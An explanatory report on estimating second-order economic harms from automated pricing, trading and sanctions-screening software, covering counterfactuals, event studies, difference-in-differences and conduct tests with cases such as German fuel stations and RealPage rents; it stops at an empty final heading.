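# Tracing second-order economic harms from automated decisions through supply chains and prices

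## The chain from an automated decision to a household's loss

A second-order economic harm is a loss that a firm's decision causes, through other firms' costs, prices or supplies, to people who have not dealt with that firm. This report covers automated decisions, in which software sets a price, makes a trade, or refuses a payment or shipment, or recommends one of these actions and people usually accept. Tracing the harm means estimating how much of a loss, sometimes several firms away, the decision caused. The methods come from economics, competition law and statistics, and most are older than the software.

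Pricing software uses data on demand, rivals' prices and customers' behaviour to change a seller's prices faster than any person could. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, credit it with matching supply to demand, improving stock control and helping new firms find customers. They also warn that rival sellers' programs may reach prices above the competitive level without anyone agreeing to it.

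Trading software buys and sells shares, commodities and contracts on their future prices, following rules that a trader sets beforehand. Traders often use it to break a large order into small pieces so that the order does not push the price against them.

Screening software compares the names on payments and shipments with sanctions lists, which name the people, firms and ships with which a government forbids business. The Wolfsberg Group's *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2020) explains that this becomes hard when names cross alphabets and languages or come with acronyms and aliases, and that automated systems add "fuzzy matching", which flags names that are merely close. This produces false matches. Latvijas Banka (2024), Latvia's central bank, describes an institution that judged it inefficient to screen against "weak aliases" because doing so flooded the system with false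 matches.

### One rise in the price of diesel

In a hypothetical case, a company with truck stops along a highway adopts pricing software. The software recommends a diesel price ten cents a gallon higher than the managers would have chosen, and they accept it. A haulier who fills up there and carries vegetables to a supermarket adds some of the extra fuel cost to its rates. Economists call the part of a cost rise that a firm adds to its own price pass-through. The supermarket then decides how much of the haulier's increase to add to its food prices. Farmers also pay more to run tractors, and makers of packaging pay more for deliveries, so the rise spreads across industries that sell to one another. A family that pays more for food and buys less of it loses both the extra money and the food it goes without.

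The first half of this story resembles a real case. In June 2026, plaintiffs seeking to represent California drivers sued Marathon, Circle K and other operators of petrol stations over their use of Kalibrate's fuel-pricing software. According to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026), they allege that one of its tools helps nearly all the stations in an area raise prices together. They cite research that found rises of about 6 cents a gallon, and up to 30 cents where many stations use such software, and they estimate that each extra cent costs $134 million a year across the state. Kalibrate says its technology is lawful, in a statement republished by Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group. Taxes, environmental fees and the war with Iran also keep Californian fuel expensive. The proposed class consists of people who bought fuel at the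 stations, so it would exclude the family in the invented case unless they had also bought fuel there.

The diesel surge of 2026 illustrates the second half of the chain, although a war caused it rather than software. Trucks carry 92% of American dairy products, fruit, vegetables and nuts (Shi and Chang, 2025). Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Diesel's record $5.85 per gallon price threatens higher grocery bills*, reported that refrigerated goods tend to rise in price first. In July, overall grocery prices were 2.7% higher than a year earlier, while seafood was up 7% and fresh fruit 4.9%. Higher diesel prices can take a long time to reach shoppers. David Ortega, a food economist whom Grantham-Philips interviewed, explained that existing freight contracts and retailers' margins absorb much of the cost at first, and that firms pass on more of it as they renew their contracts.

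### First-order and second-order harm

The haulier in the invented case suffers a first-order harm, a loss to someone who deals directly with the system's user. The supermarket and the family suffer second-order harms, as does a grower who sells fewer vegetables because shoppers have cut back. The harm passes down the supply chain to the family and back up it to the grower. JC Post's *Higher diesel prices ripple through food supply chain* (2026) notes that people who never buy diesel can still feel its price at the grocery store, as the family does.

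Adding the haulier's higher fuel bill to the family's higher food bill would count some of the loss twice. If the haulier passes on the whole ten cents, it loses little beyond some custom and its customers bear the rest, but if it passes on nothing, the harm stops with the haulier. In the autumn of 2026, businesses absorbed much of the increase before it reached households. Ma (2026), in *For one grocery chain, the cost to ship lettuce now tops the*, drew on the Federal Reserve's October survey of businesses, in which carriers that had locked in their rates before diesel prices rose reported running down their savings, cutting maintenance or delaying the purchase of fuel-efficient trucks. A regional grocer in the same survey was paying more to ship a head of lettuce from California than for the lettuce itself, and could not pass the cost on to its customers.

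In this report, "second-order" describes a harm's distance from the automated decision, not its size. Economists also use the term for a loss that is small because it grows with the square of a price change. A second-order harm in the sense used here can exceed the first-order harm that caused it.

The chain is slightly different for the other two systems, trading and screening. In trading, the first price change happens on an exchange, and the person on the other side of the trade bears the first-order harm. A second-order harm arises if, say, a baker pays more for flour because the mill's supplier sets its price by the exchange. In screening, the sender and intended recipient bear the first-order harm when a payment or cargo fails to arrive. Prices move only when the recipient's customers run short and have to buy elsewhere.

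### No decision, or a decision without software

Calling the family's extra spending a harm means comparing it with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) presents as prominent an account in which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had nobody taken it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies programs that advise human experts, and counts a program as harmful when an expert makes a worse decision about someone with its help than the expert would have made alone. An analyst can therefore compare the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had made a decision, or if someone had made one without the software. These comparisons give different answers for all three kinds of system.

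Suppose wholesale diesel at the truck stop rises by 30 cents a gallon overnight and the software raises the pump price by 40 cents. Compared with keeping yesterday's price, each buyer loses 40 cents a gallon. If a manager working without the software would have added 30 cents, the automation costs the buyer only 10 cents. If the manager would have added 45 cents, the software saves the buyer 5 cents, even though the buyer still pays 40 cents more than the day before.

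In trading, the best-known example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A large investor sold 75,000 futures contracts on a share index in about twenty minutes, using a program that set its pace by trading volume and ignored price and time. If the comparison is with no sale at all, the sale's whole effect on prices counts. But the same investor had earlier made a sale of similar size, partly by hand and partly with programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. If the comparison is with a slower sale like that one, only the disturbance caused by the speed counts. The earlier sale is an imperfect stand-in for one without software, since it also relied partly on programs.

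A lecture by Digital AI Finance gives a teaching example of payment screening. A bank's software holds a transfer of $4,200 because the name on it scores an 87% match with a listed name, and the bank's threshold is 80%. Three days later an analyst finds that the customer is a different person and releases the money. Because banks are required to screen, the software's effect should be measured against a clerk checking every name by hand, rather than against no screening, which would count all three days as harm. If the clerk would have reached this payment in two days, the software added one day of delay; if the clerk would have needed a week, it saved four. If the name did belong to a listed person, the clerk and the software would both refuse the payment, so the loss to the supplier's customers would come entirely from the refusal and not from the automation.

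The right comparison depends on its purpose, and statistics alone cannot settle it. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) gives the example of public authorities that sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers. The companies could have argued that smokers die younger and so cost the health service less. Courts have usually refused to hear that defence. As a matter of policy, they compare the actual world with one in which people live exactly as long but smoke less and are healthier. Similarly, a court deciding whether pricing software injured buyers needs to know the price sellers would have set without it. A government that wants to know what its sanctions cost ordinary people needs to compare the actual world with one without the refusals, whether a clerk or a program made them.

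### Why attributing a loss is harder than forecasting one

Forecasting means predicting what a cause will lead to, while attribution means working out how much of a past loss a given cause produced. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that the effects of causes are far easier to study than the causes of effects, and Dawid and colleagues show why with an example about aspirin. Suppose that in a large, careful trial, 30% of people who take aspirin for a headache recover within half an hour, compared with 12% of those who don't. That is all the information Ann needs to decide whether to take aspirin for her headache.

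Now suppose she took the aspirin, recovered, and asks whether it was the cause. Out of a hundred people like her, thirty recover with aspirin, and at most twelve of those thirty would have recovered anyway. The chance that aspirin cured her is therefore at least 18 in 30, or 60%. It could be as high as 100%, because the twelve who would have recovered without aspirin may all be people whose headaches it prolonged. A bigger trial would not narrow that range, since nobody can observe the same person with and without aspirin.

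A money loss is harder to analyze because it comes in amounts, whereas Ann's headache either went or stayed. Statisticians began studying outcomes of this kind later than yes-or-no ones, and *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) still looks for bounds on the probability of causation, as well as for the conditions that would determine it exactly.

The family's food bill raises the same problem, but with many more causes. An economist may be able to forecast how much a ten-cent rise in the price of diesel tends to add to an average bill. To attribute part of last month's bill to the software, the economist must know what this family would have paid without those ten cents, in a year when the average price of diesel rose from about $3.76 a gallon before the war to $6.30 in mid-October. Other causes can even hide the effect. Grantham-Philips reports that lettuce cost more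 to transport in July but fell in price because an outbreak of the parasite cyclospora had put shoppers off it. Anyone who looked only at the shelf price would conclude that more expensive diesel had done no harm, though lettuce might have been even cheaper without it.

The problem is less severe for whole groups. Eighteen extra recoveries per hundred is a firm figure even if nobody can say which eighteen people they were. Likewise, a researcher may be able to estimate what a price rise cost all the households in a region without knowing what it cost any one of them, but still needs a credible estimate of what those households would have paid otherwise.

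### Evidence at every link

*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) works out how much can be learned by checking a causal chain step by step. In a simple chain, where each event acts only on the next, the first event affects the last only if every link holds. If the links are independent, the probability that they all hold is the product of their individual probabilities, so four links at 80% each give about 41%.

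They also found that evidence along the chain is better at ruling a cause out than at proving it. In their example, a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds, which puts the chance that it helped a particular healthy child between 50% and 100%. If researchers could check an endless series of similar steps in between, and every one came out as expected, the lower limit would rise only to 58%. A single check at a decisive step can raise it to two thirds, the most any chain can achieve. A negative finding in the right place can bring the probability down to zero. In the invented case, a haulier whose rates stayed fixed all autumn cannot have passed the software's ten cents on to the price of vegetables. However, the result applies only to a single line of cause and effect, and diesel can also affect vegetable prices in other ways, such as through the cost of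 running the farmer's tractor.

Evidence about one link is also a poor guide to the next link, or to the same link in another market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that German fuel stations' margins rose when they adopted pricing software. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, found somewhat lower margins on average at Swedish stations using AI, with relatively higher prices during the afternoon peak. Only a handful of Swedish stations used AI, so the finding is weak evidence about the effects of wide adoption, but it shows that nobody can assume the direction of the first price change.

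Hauliers don't pass on their costs uniformly either. Supply Chain Management Review's *Who pays for rising diesel costs?* describes research which found that trucking rates include the full cost of state diesel taxes, and sometimes more. But when FreightWaves' *Does the price of diesel drive truckload rates?* compared costs and rates, the cost of running a truck had risen by more than 30% since 2019, while rates for single loads had risen by only about 10%. The first finding concerns a lasting tax on every carrier in a state and the second concerns several years of mixed cost rises, so neither directly measures how a haulier would respond to a ten-cent rise in the pump price.

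The share of a cost that is passed on to shoppers can vary between types of the same product. Gafarov, Hasbany and Hilscher (2025), in *Diesel Price Pass-Through*, followed diesel prices through to American milk prices and found that pass-through peaked at 23% for shops' own brands of conventional milk and at 10% for national brands. For organic milk, they could not distinguish it from zero.

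## Isolating the system's effect on a price: event studies and group comparisons

Every calculation further along the chain starts from the size of the first price change, so an error in that figure carries through to the estimated effect on a household's bill. Economists usually estimate the change in one of two ways. An event study compares a price just after a dated event with the price expected without it. A group comparison compares the prices of sellers who use the software with those of sellers who don't.

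### The event study step by step

Event studies come from finance, where MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, used them to measure how an event changes a firm's value. The same arithmetic works for a metal, a grain or anything else that trades daily.

The analyst begins with an estimation window, a run of ordinary trading days before the event. For each of those days the analyst compares the percentage change in the good's price, called its return, with the return on the market as a whole, and fits a straight line:

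expected return = a + b × (market return)

Here a is the usual daily percentage change in the good's price when the market is flat, and b is the percentage by which the price tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The event window covers the days on which the event could have affected the price. For each of these days, the analyst subtracts the expected return from the actual return to get the abnormal return. The sum of the abnormal returns over the window is the cumulative abnormal return.

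To judge whether that total is large, the analyst compares it with its standard error, the typical size of the total that ordinary fluctuations alone would produce. If daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of s, and one day's abnormal return does not help predict the next day's, the standard error over n days is s × √n.

Suppose a metal has an a of 0 and a b of 0.8. On the day of a news event, the market rises by 1% and the metal by 6%. The expected return is 0.8%, so the abnormal return is 5.2%. If the daily standard deviation is 1.5%, the jump is about 3.5 standard errors, which would very rarely happen by chance. Now suppose the same 5.2% arrives gradually over ten days. The standard error grows to 1.5% × √10, or 4.7%, so the effect is only 1.1 standard errors. Ordinary fluctuations would cause a movement that large, up or down, in about one of every four ten-day periods.

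A haulier who raises its rates as contracts come up for renewal spreads the increase over months. Over sixty trading days, roughly a quarter of a year, the standard error in the example reaches 11.6%, and the price would have to rise by about 23% before anyone could tell the effect from noise. Uncertainty about a adds to the error, because the analyst adds the same small daily mistake sixty times. Few second-order effects come close to 23%. An event study can measure a jump on an exchange, but it misses slow effects downstream.

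### Choosing the dates

*Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (2023) defines the event date as the day the market first learns the news. For the American sanctions on the aluminium producer Rusal in 2018, that is the day they were announced, not the day a bank's software first refused a payment. An event study around the announcement therefore measures the market's reaction to the sanctions as a whole and cannot separate out the added effect of automated screening.

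Traders may also anticipate the news. If half of the metal's 5.2% rise had come in the week before the announcement, the announcement day would show a rise of only 2.6%, or 1.7 standard errors, and a real effect would look doubtful. A longer event window would capture the earlier rise but also more unrelated news, a trade-off described by EventStudyTools, a website on the method. The length of the estimation window matters less. According to the same website, a review of 400 event studies found estimation windows of 30 to 750 days, and results change little once the window exceeds about 100 days. MacKinlay's example uses a 250-day estimation window and a 41-day event window.

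Adjusting for the market return removes the effect of news that moves all prices at once, but not of news about the metal alone. If a mine closes on the day of the sanctions, the abnormal return includes both effects. Such coincidences may average out in a study of hundreds of mergers, but they can't in a study of one sanctions order.

Adjusting for the market return can also remove part of the effect being measured. If the metal makes up a tenth of the market index, its own jump accounts for part of the index's 1% rise. In the example, the true effect would then be about 5.7%, not the estimated 5.2%. The same problem is much larger in comparisons between groups of sellers.

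### Difference-in-differences

Event studies suit sanctions and large trades better than pricing software, because petrol stations seldom announce that they have bought it. Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, so it needs no market reaction. Suppose diesel rises over a year from $4.00 to $4.40 a gallon at truck stops with the software, and from $3.90 to $4.20 at truck stops without it. The estimated effect of the software is the 40-cent rise minus the 30-cent rise, or 10 cents. The two groups may start at different prices, but the method requires parallel trends, meaning that without the software both groups' prices would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually check whether the groups' prices moved together beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but it isn't proven.

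Brazil's competition authority, CADE, used this method on Aprix, a program that recommends daily prices for petrol station managers to approve. According to *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026), CADE's economists compared weekly prices at client stations with prices at other stations in the same municipality from January 2015 to May 2022. They linked the software with increases of two to three centavos a litre, or 0.5% to 0.8% of the earlier price for petrol and 0.7% to 1.1% for ethanol. The range for diesel was 0.3% to 1.3%, and they found no consistent effect for natural gas. They called the size of the effect "low" and warned that other factors could explain it. CADE announced a settlement with the software's maker in April 2026, and its investigation continues.

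The economists did not know when each station had signed up, so they used early 2020 as the start date for all of them, as Aprix reportedly expanded its client base by 500% that year. A station that joined in January 2021 would therefore count as a user for a year before it had the software. If the software's effect were constant, the estimate for that station would be only about three fifths of the true effect. The pandemic also began to cut driving in early 2020, which would distort the result if client stations depended more or less on commuters than their neighbours did.

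### Sellers who adopt at different times

Even with exact adoption dates, estimates can be wrong when stations adopt the software at different times. Suppose the software adds 1 cent to a station's price in its first year and 4 cents by its second, and station A adopts it a year before station B. During B's first year with the software, B's price rises by 1 cent because of it, while A's rises by a further 3 cents. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B would conclude that the software cut prices by 2 cents, although it raised them at both stations. An ordinary regression covering all stations and dates includes some comparisons like this, which the analyst may not notice.

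The econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a remedy in 2021. Their method estimates a separate effect for each group of sellers that adopted at the same time, in each later period. It compares each group only with sellers that never adopted or had not yet adopted, then averages the effects. The estimates for each period also show whether an effect grows.

Neither approach helps when a change reaches every seller in a country at once. Synthetic control was designed for cases where only one place is affected. The analyst looks for a weighted mixture of unaffected places, say 60% of one country's price and 40% of another's, that closely followed the affected country's price for years before the change. The estimated effect is the gap between the country's price and the mixture after the change. To see whether the gap could be chance, the analyst repeats the exercise for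 places where nothing happened. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) cites a synthetic control study of Austria's fuel-price law, which lets stations raise prices only once a day.

### Instruments for adoption

Sellers also choose whether to adopt. A plain comparison overstates the software's effect if well-run stations, which would have earned more anyway, buy it more often, and understates the effect if struggling stations do. Economists get around this with an instrument, something that changes the chance of adoption but affects prices in no other way. Suppose stations near an installer are 50 percentage points more likely to adopt and earn half a cent more per litre. If the installer's location affects earnings only through adoption, the half-cent average comes from an additional half of the stations adopting, so adoption adds one cent per litre.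 The result depends on that assumption, which the data cannot fully test.

### The German petrol stations

The best-known measurement of pricing software's effect, by Assad and colleagues, combines several of these methods. Since 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change to a public database almost as it happens. Assad and colleagues used the reports from 2016 to 2018, which covered about 16,000 stations. They subtracted tax and the regional wholesale price from the pump price to get each station's margin, which averaged 8.3 cents a litre on a pump price of €1.36.

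Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that firms rarely disclose their pricing technology. They had no list of stations using pricing software, so they inferred adoption from how each station set its prices. In the version of the study that the *Journal of Political Economy* accepted, they tracked four markers: how often a station changed its price in a day, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. For each marker they tested every week for a structural break, a point at which the station's behaviour changed and stayed changed, and picked the week with the strongest evidence. Every series has some week that fits best, so a single break is weak evidence, and they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two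 markers broke within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when vendors were advertising the software in Germany.

Their instrument for a station's adoption was the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted the software. Brands often train and subsidize their stations when new equipment arrives, so a brand's enthusiasm should influence a station's choice without depending on that station's own circumstances. As a check, in their January 2021 draft, they replaced each station's brand with a random one, and the effect vanished. They also used local broadband quality as an instrument, because the software runs over the internet, and found similar but somewhat larger effects.

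Using the brand instrument, Assad and colleagues estimate that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Stations that were alone in their postcode saw no significant change. In postcodes with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station had adopted, compared with postcodes where none had, and did not rise where only some had. Assad and colleagues attribute the increase to weaker competition, because a station without rivals should also have gained if the software had merely predicted demand or costs better.

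The 2021 draft contains further evidence on how this might happen. When two rivals had both adopted, each became more likely to match the other's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise, and the more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Margins did not begin to rise until about a year after both had adopted. That delay is consistent with programs gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable. Effects that grow over time in this way also make staggered adoption hard to analyze, but most stations never adopted, which limits how often early adopters served as the comparison for later ones.

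The estimates changed as the work progressed. A 2020 draft, which the economics department of Queen's University lists under Assad, put the average gain in margins at 9% and the gain with two adopters at 28%. The January 2021 draft put them at 9% and 38%. A notice from MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, for a talk by one of the four researchers gives 30% for two- and three-station markets. The evidence for a large effect where every station adopts is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one figure.

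A haulier passes on the rise in price, which can be small even when the percentage rise in the margin is large. In the 2021 draft, the average adopter's price rose by only 0.6 cents a litre, less than 0.5%. Where two rivals both adopted, it rose by 4 cents, or about 3%.

### What the German study cannot show

Nobody outside the companies knows which stations used the software, or which vendor supplied it. The researchers relied partly on a trade magazine that described a program from the Danish firm a2i as available in Germany, but a2i told them it had never been active there. A break in pricing behaviour might therefore reflect some other change, such as a brand's head office rewriting its pricing rules by hand. Such a change would also undermine the instrument, because it would affect all the brand's stations and could raise their margins directly. The test with random brands does not rule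 this out. But stations that had adopted the software before 2016 would show no break and would count as non-users, which would make the measured effect too small.

*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, also notes that the study does not establish whether competing stations used the same program or different ones. A shared program can pool information from rivals, while separate programs would have to arrive at high prices independently, and the law may treat the two cases differently. The researchers had no sales figures, so they could estimate how much prices rose but not how much drivers lost.

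Friberg's Swedish study avoids the biggest of these problems because Friberg had records of which program each station used, and when. The lower margins at its few AI stations seem at odds with the German result, but the German gains were largest in markets where every station used AI, and hardly any Swedish market could have had that. Simpler programs that follow fixed rules are widespread in Sweden. Friberg's evidence from places with two stations suggests that programs respond to price cuts faster than people do, which supports the German study's explanation of how rivals discourage undercutting.

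### When the comparison group moves too

All these comparisons assume that the software doesn't affect the comparison group, but pricing software may well do so. When some stations raise their prices, others nearby can raise theirs without losing customers, a response that competition economists call the umbrella effect.

If the software raises its users' prices by 10 cents a gallon and nearby stations without it raise theirs by 6 cents in response, the difference-in-differences estimate is 4 cents. If the users sell 40% of the fuel in the area, the average buyer pays 7.6 cents more (40% of 10 plus 60% of 6). An analyst who relied on the 4-cent estimate would calculate an average increase of 1.6 cents (40% of 4) and miss about four fifths of the harm. If the neighbours matched the full 10 cents, the estimate would be zero. The comparison always cancels out the part of the increase that the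 whole market shares, which is the part most likely to reach other industries because a haulier cannot avoid it by driving to another truck stop.

The Brazilian estimates are open to this objection because the comparison stations were in the same municipalities as the clients. If those stations followed Aprix's clients in raising prices, the true effect was larger than about 1%. Hanones's master's dissertation on a Brazilian fuel cartel suggests that the understatement could be large. The estimated overcharge depended on the choice of comparison. The difference-in-differences estimates averaged just 0.52% of the petrol price, which means either that the cartel raised prices very little or that the comparison stations' prices rose too.

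The comparison can also overstate the increase if rivals cut their prices to win the customers whom the software's users drive away, because those cuts widen the gap between the groups.

Comparing whole markets counts rivals' responses within each market as part of the effect. Assad and colleagues did this by comparing postcodes where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing with postcodes where none had. They also found no change where only one of two stations adopted, which suggests that there was little umbrella effect in those places. Their estimate for individual stations is more vulnerable to spillovers, because some of the non-adopters in it were next door to adopters. Spillovers could also cross postcode boundaries, since drivers do and the average station's nearest competitor was only 1.4 kilometres away. Shell's 2015 promise to match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations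 for its loyalty-card holders could also have carried a change from one postcode to the next, but leaving out Shell stations did not alter the main findings.

Researchers can test whether neighbouring stations' prices also respond by comparing those stations, as a separate group, with stations further away. Soetevent and Bružikas (2017) did this for Dutch stations that went unstaffed, a different kind of automation. Prices at the converted stations fell immediately by 1.0% to 2.1% and stayed lower, while the researchers found no statistically significant change at neighbouring stations. This makes the Dutch comparison more credible, though they might have missed a small response, and a price cut at an unstaffed station may not spread the way a price rise would.

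Stations across the street from the one being studied share its taxes, delivery costs and customers, which makes them a good match but also the most likely to react to its prices. Stations two hundred kilometres away are less likely to react, but their prices may diverge for other reasons. An analyst can report estimates for comparison stations at several distances. If the estimates grow with distance, the nearby stations were probably following the studied station's prices.

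Clean comparisons are even rarer further down the supply chain. If a supermarket charges the same price for lettuce in every region, a rise in freight costs in one region raises the price in all of them, so comparing regions shows no effect. Studies of import costs have a similar problem when a tariff lets domestic producers raise their prices too. The same happens in studies of rent-setting software when landlords who don't use it follow neighbours who do. Once nearly every seller in a market uses the same system or follows those who do, no unaffected group remains, and the analyst has to estimate from costs and demand what competing sellers would have charged.

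## Automated pricing: estimating the overcharge

The overcharge is the price a buyer paid minus the price the buyer would have paid under competition. An analyst has to estimate the competitive price from a theory of how competing sellers behave. The theory must allow for several ways pricing software can raise prices and some ways it can lower them.

### How software can raise prices

Some programs set prices by reinforcement learning, which means they try different prices and come to favour those that have earned the most profit. When two such programs compete, each may learn that undercutting the other leads to a price cut in return, and both then settle at a high price. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated two such sellers. The average price settled at 1.7, against about 1.47 under competition, roughly 60% of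 the way to the price that a single owner would choose. Each simulation ran for up to a billion rounds, far more than any shop could wait for. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, add that the best-known result of this type depends on carefully chosen settings.

A seller with a fast pricing program can raise prices even if its rival neither learns nor cooperates. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models one seller whose program can respond immediately to any price change and another that changes its price less often and cares only about its current profit. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 1.00. If the fast seller can always respond, the slow one knows that a price cut will win it few customers, so it charges 1.14 and the fast one charges 1.05.

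Prices rise much further if the fast seller also commits to a pricing rule and does not change the program. In the example, the program charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise charges whatever price is most profitable given the rival's. The rival earns 0.76 by charging 2.15 and cannot earn more at any other price. The fast seller's profit rises from 0.75 to 1.21. A cartel of the two sellers would set both prices at 2.00, so the slower seller's customers pay more than they would under a cartel. This is an extreme case that assumes instant reactions and permanent commitment. It demonstrates a mechanism but does not estimate its size in any real market.

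Software can also raise prices by mistake. A common type of pricing program fits a demand curve to a seller's own past prices and sales, then picks the most profitable price without accounting for competitors' prices. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 100 items, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's price. A shop that raises its price by a dollar loses two sales. If its rival raises its price by a dollar at the same time, the shop loses only one, and the program underestimates by half how much the shop's own price affects its sales. Competing shops that understood demand would charge $33.33. If the two prices always moved together, both programs would settle on $50, which is what a single owner of both shops would charge.

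Baek and colleagues prove that prices can move together without any contact between the sellers. In their model, each seller first tries random prices independently, then lets a pricing program take over. If the starting prices are similar and on the same side of the competitive price, later prices drift in the same direction and the error persists. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible starting points lead to high prices. Simulations based on rental housing in Greater Boston also produced prices above the competitive level. But in two other recent studies they cite, sellers keep experimenting with independent random prices and prices return to the competitive level, so the risk of high prices is greater when programs stop experimenting.

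A supplier that sells software to many competitors could raise prices on purpose. A landlord who raises the rent loses some tenants to other buildings. If those buildings use the same program, the supplier could treat the departing tenants as another client's gain and recommend higher rents to everyone. The economist Joseph Harrington has argued that suppliers should prefer competitive prices because overpricing would put off new clients. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) answer in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that the gain from coordinated prices grows with the number of clients, which could help a supplier keep its existing clients.

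### How software can lower prices

Better forecasts can lower prices. A landlord who can't predict next month's demand may hold a flat empty in the hope of a tenant who will pay more. Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that a good forecast reduces the gain from waiting, so the landlord accepts a lower rent and keeps more flats full. Software may also alert a landlord sooner that the market has weakened.

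Pricing algorithms can also affect prices through advertising. On a site like Amazon, sellers bid for sponsored places at the top of the search results and recover the cost through their prices. In Zhao and Berman's simulations, programs that set both prices and bids learned to bid less against each other. When most shoppers looked only at the first result, competing sellers would have bid heavily for it, so the saving on ads was large enough to bring prices below the competitive level. In a year of Amazon data that Zhao and Berman collected on 2,382 search terms, prices were lower where sellers used algorithms heavily and shoppers looked at few results, but they caution that this is a correlation.

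### Rents in the recession and the recovery

Pricing software can raise or lower prices, so its effect has to be measured in each market. Calder-Wang and Kim measured it for American rents. RealPage sells programs that recommend a rent for each flat, and managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the recommendations. In December 2017 it bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which had a similar market share. RealPage's own figures imply that its programs, including LRO, cover about 4.2 million homes, a tenth of all rented homes in American metropolitan areas.

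Calder-Wang and Kim knew which landlords used the software, whereas the researchers who studied German petrol stations had to infer adoption. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out which program each management company used and when it started using it. They matched this to yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019 a quarter of the buildings and a third of the flats used pricing software. Their count of 2.42 million flats is close to the 2.55 million that RealPage's disclosures imply. The data list each building's manager only as of 2019, so some buildings may count as users before a company with the software took them over, which would make the measured differences too small.

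The study compared users of automated pricing with non-users in the same city and quality bracket, using the Callaway and Sant'Anna method for staggered adoption. In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, users charged nearly 4% less than non-users. In each year from 2014 to 2018, users charged 1.8% to 2.7% more than non-users and had more empty flats.

Landlords acting together would not charge less than their competitors in a recession, so the 2009 result suggests that the software cut rents promptly while other landlords held out for rents that tenants would no longer pay. The higher rents in the recovery are harder to interpret, because they could come from software that responds early to rising demand or from software that coordinates landlords.

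Calder-Wang and Kim therefore looked at how users' rents and occupancy varied with the number of other users nearby. If the software only helped landlords react promptly, more users in a growing neighbourhood would mean fewer flats let at outdated low rents. Each user would then face more demand, and both rents and occupancy would rise. If the software coordinated their pricing, rents would rise and occupancy would fall. In neighbourhoods where the share of flats using the same program was ten percentage points higher, users' rents were 0.4% to 0.7% higher and their occupancy was about half a percentage point lower. The share of flats using the other program made no significant difference. This looks like coordination within each program, but buildings in those neighbourhoods might have had higher costs.

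### Demand, markups and the conduct test

To separate coordination from cost, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants choose homes in ten cities. In their model, each household picks the home that suits it best, given the rent, the number of bedrooms, the building's age and class, and some qualities that the data do not record. The weight on each feature varies with income, age and household size. Calder-Wang and Kim chose the weights that best reproduced each building's share of tenants and the kinds of household living in each type of flat. Popular buildings charge more, so rent and demand affect each other. To account for this, the researchers used a measure of how closely a building's competitors resemble it as an instrument for rent.

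The model gives the elasticity of demand, the percentage of tenants a landlord loses by raising the rent by 1%. For a typical building it is about 3.3, and for all the buildings in the data acting together it is 1.3. Elasticity determines the markup, the gap between the price and the cost of supplying one more unit. For a landlord with a single building, the most profitable markup is

markup = rent ÷ elasticity

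At the average 2019 rent of $1,798, an elasticity of 3.26 implies a markup of about $552. Landlords who set rents together have a higher markup because some tenants who leave one building move to another in the group, so the group loses fewer tenants for each 1% rent increase.

A conduct test uses these markups to check whether observed prices fit competing sellers or sellers acting as one. Suppose a building charges $1,840 in rent where its neighbours use the same program, and an identical building charges $1,800 where they don't. A model of competition gives both the same markup, so it implies that the first building costs $40 more to run. If this pattern recurs wherever users of one program cluster, competition becomes a poor explanation, since the neighbours' software shouldn't raise a building's boiler and cleaning costs. A model of coordination gives the first building a higher markup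 and leaves the costs equal.

In the full test, Calder-Wang and Kim subtract each model's predicted markup from the rent to get the implied cost, allowing costs to rise steeply as a building fills up. They then check whether the unexplained part of the cost correlates with factors that should affect markups but not costs. The model with the weaker correlation fits better. A score above 1.96 favours coordination, a score below −1.96 favours competition, and anything in between is inconclusive.

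For 2009 to 2017, the scores were between 2.2 and 3 for each program, favouring coordination among LRO's users and among RealPage's users. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, after the purchase, the score for coordination among all of RealPage's customers was 1.48, which is inconclusive. RealPage says it kept the two programs' databases separate.

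The test only identifies the better of two models, and both could be wrong. It also can't show how landlords came to charge coordinated prices. Calder-Wang and Kim mention that programs that ignore competitors, like those Baek and colleagues studied, could produce the same result. In slides presented at a Federal Trade Commission conference on 24 February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim describe their findings as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

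### Why the estimates differ

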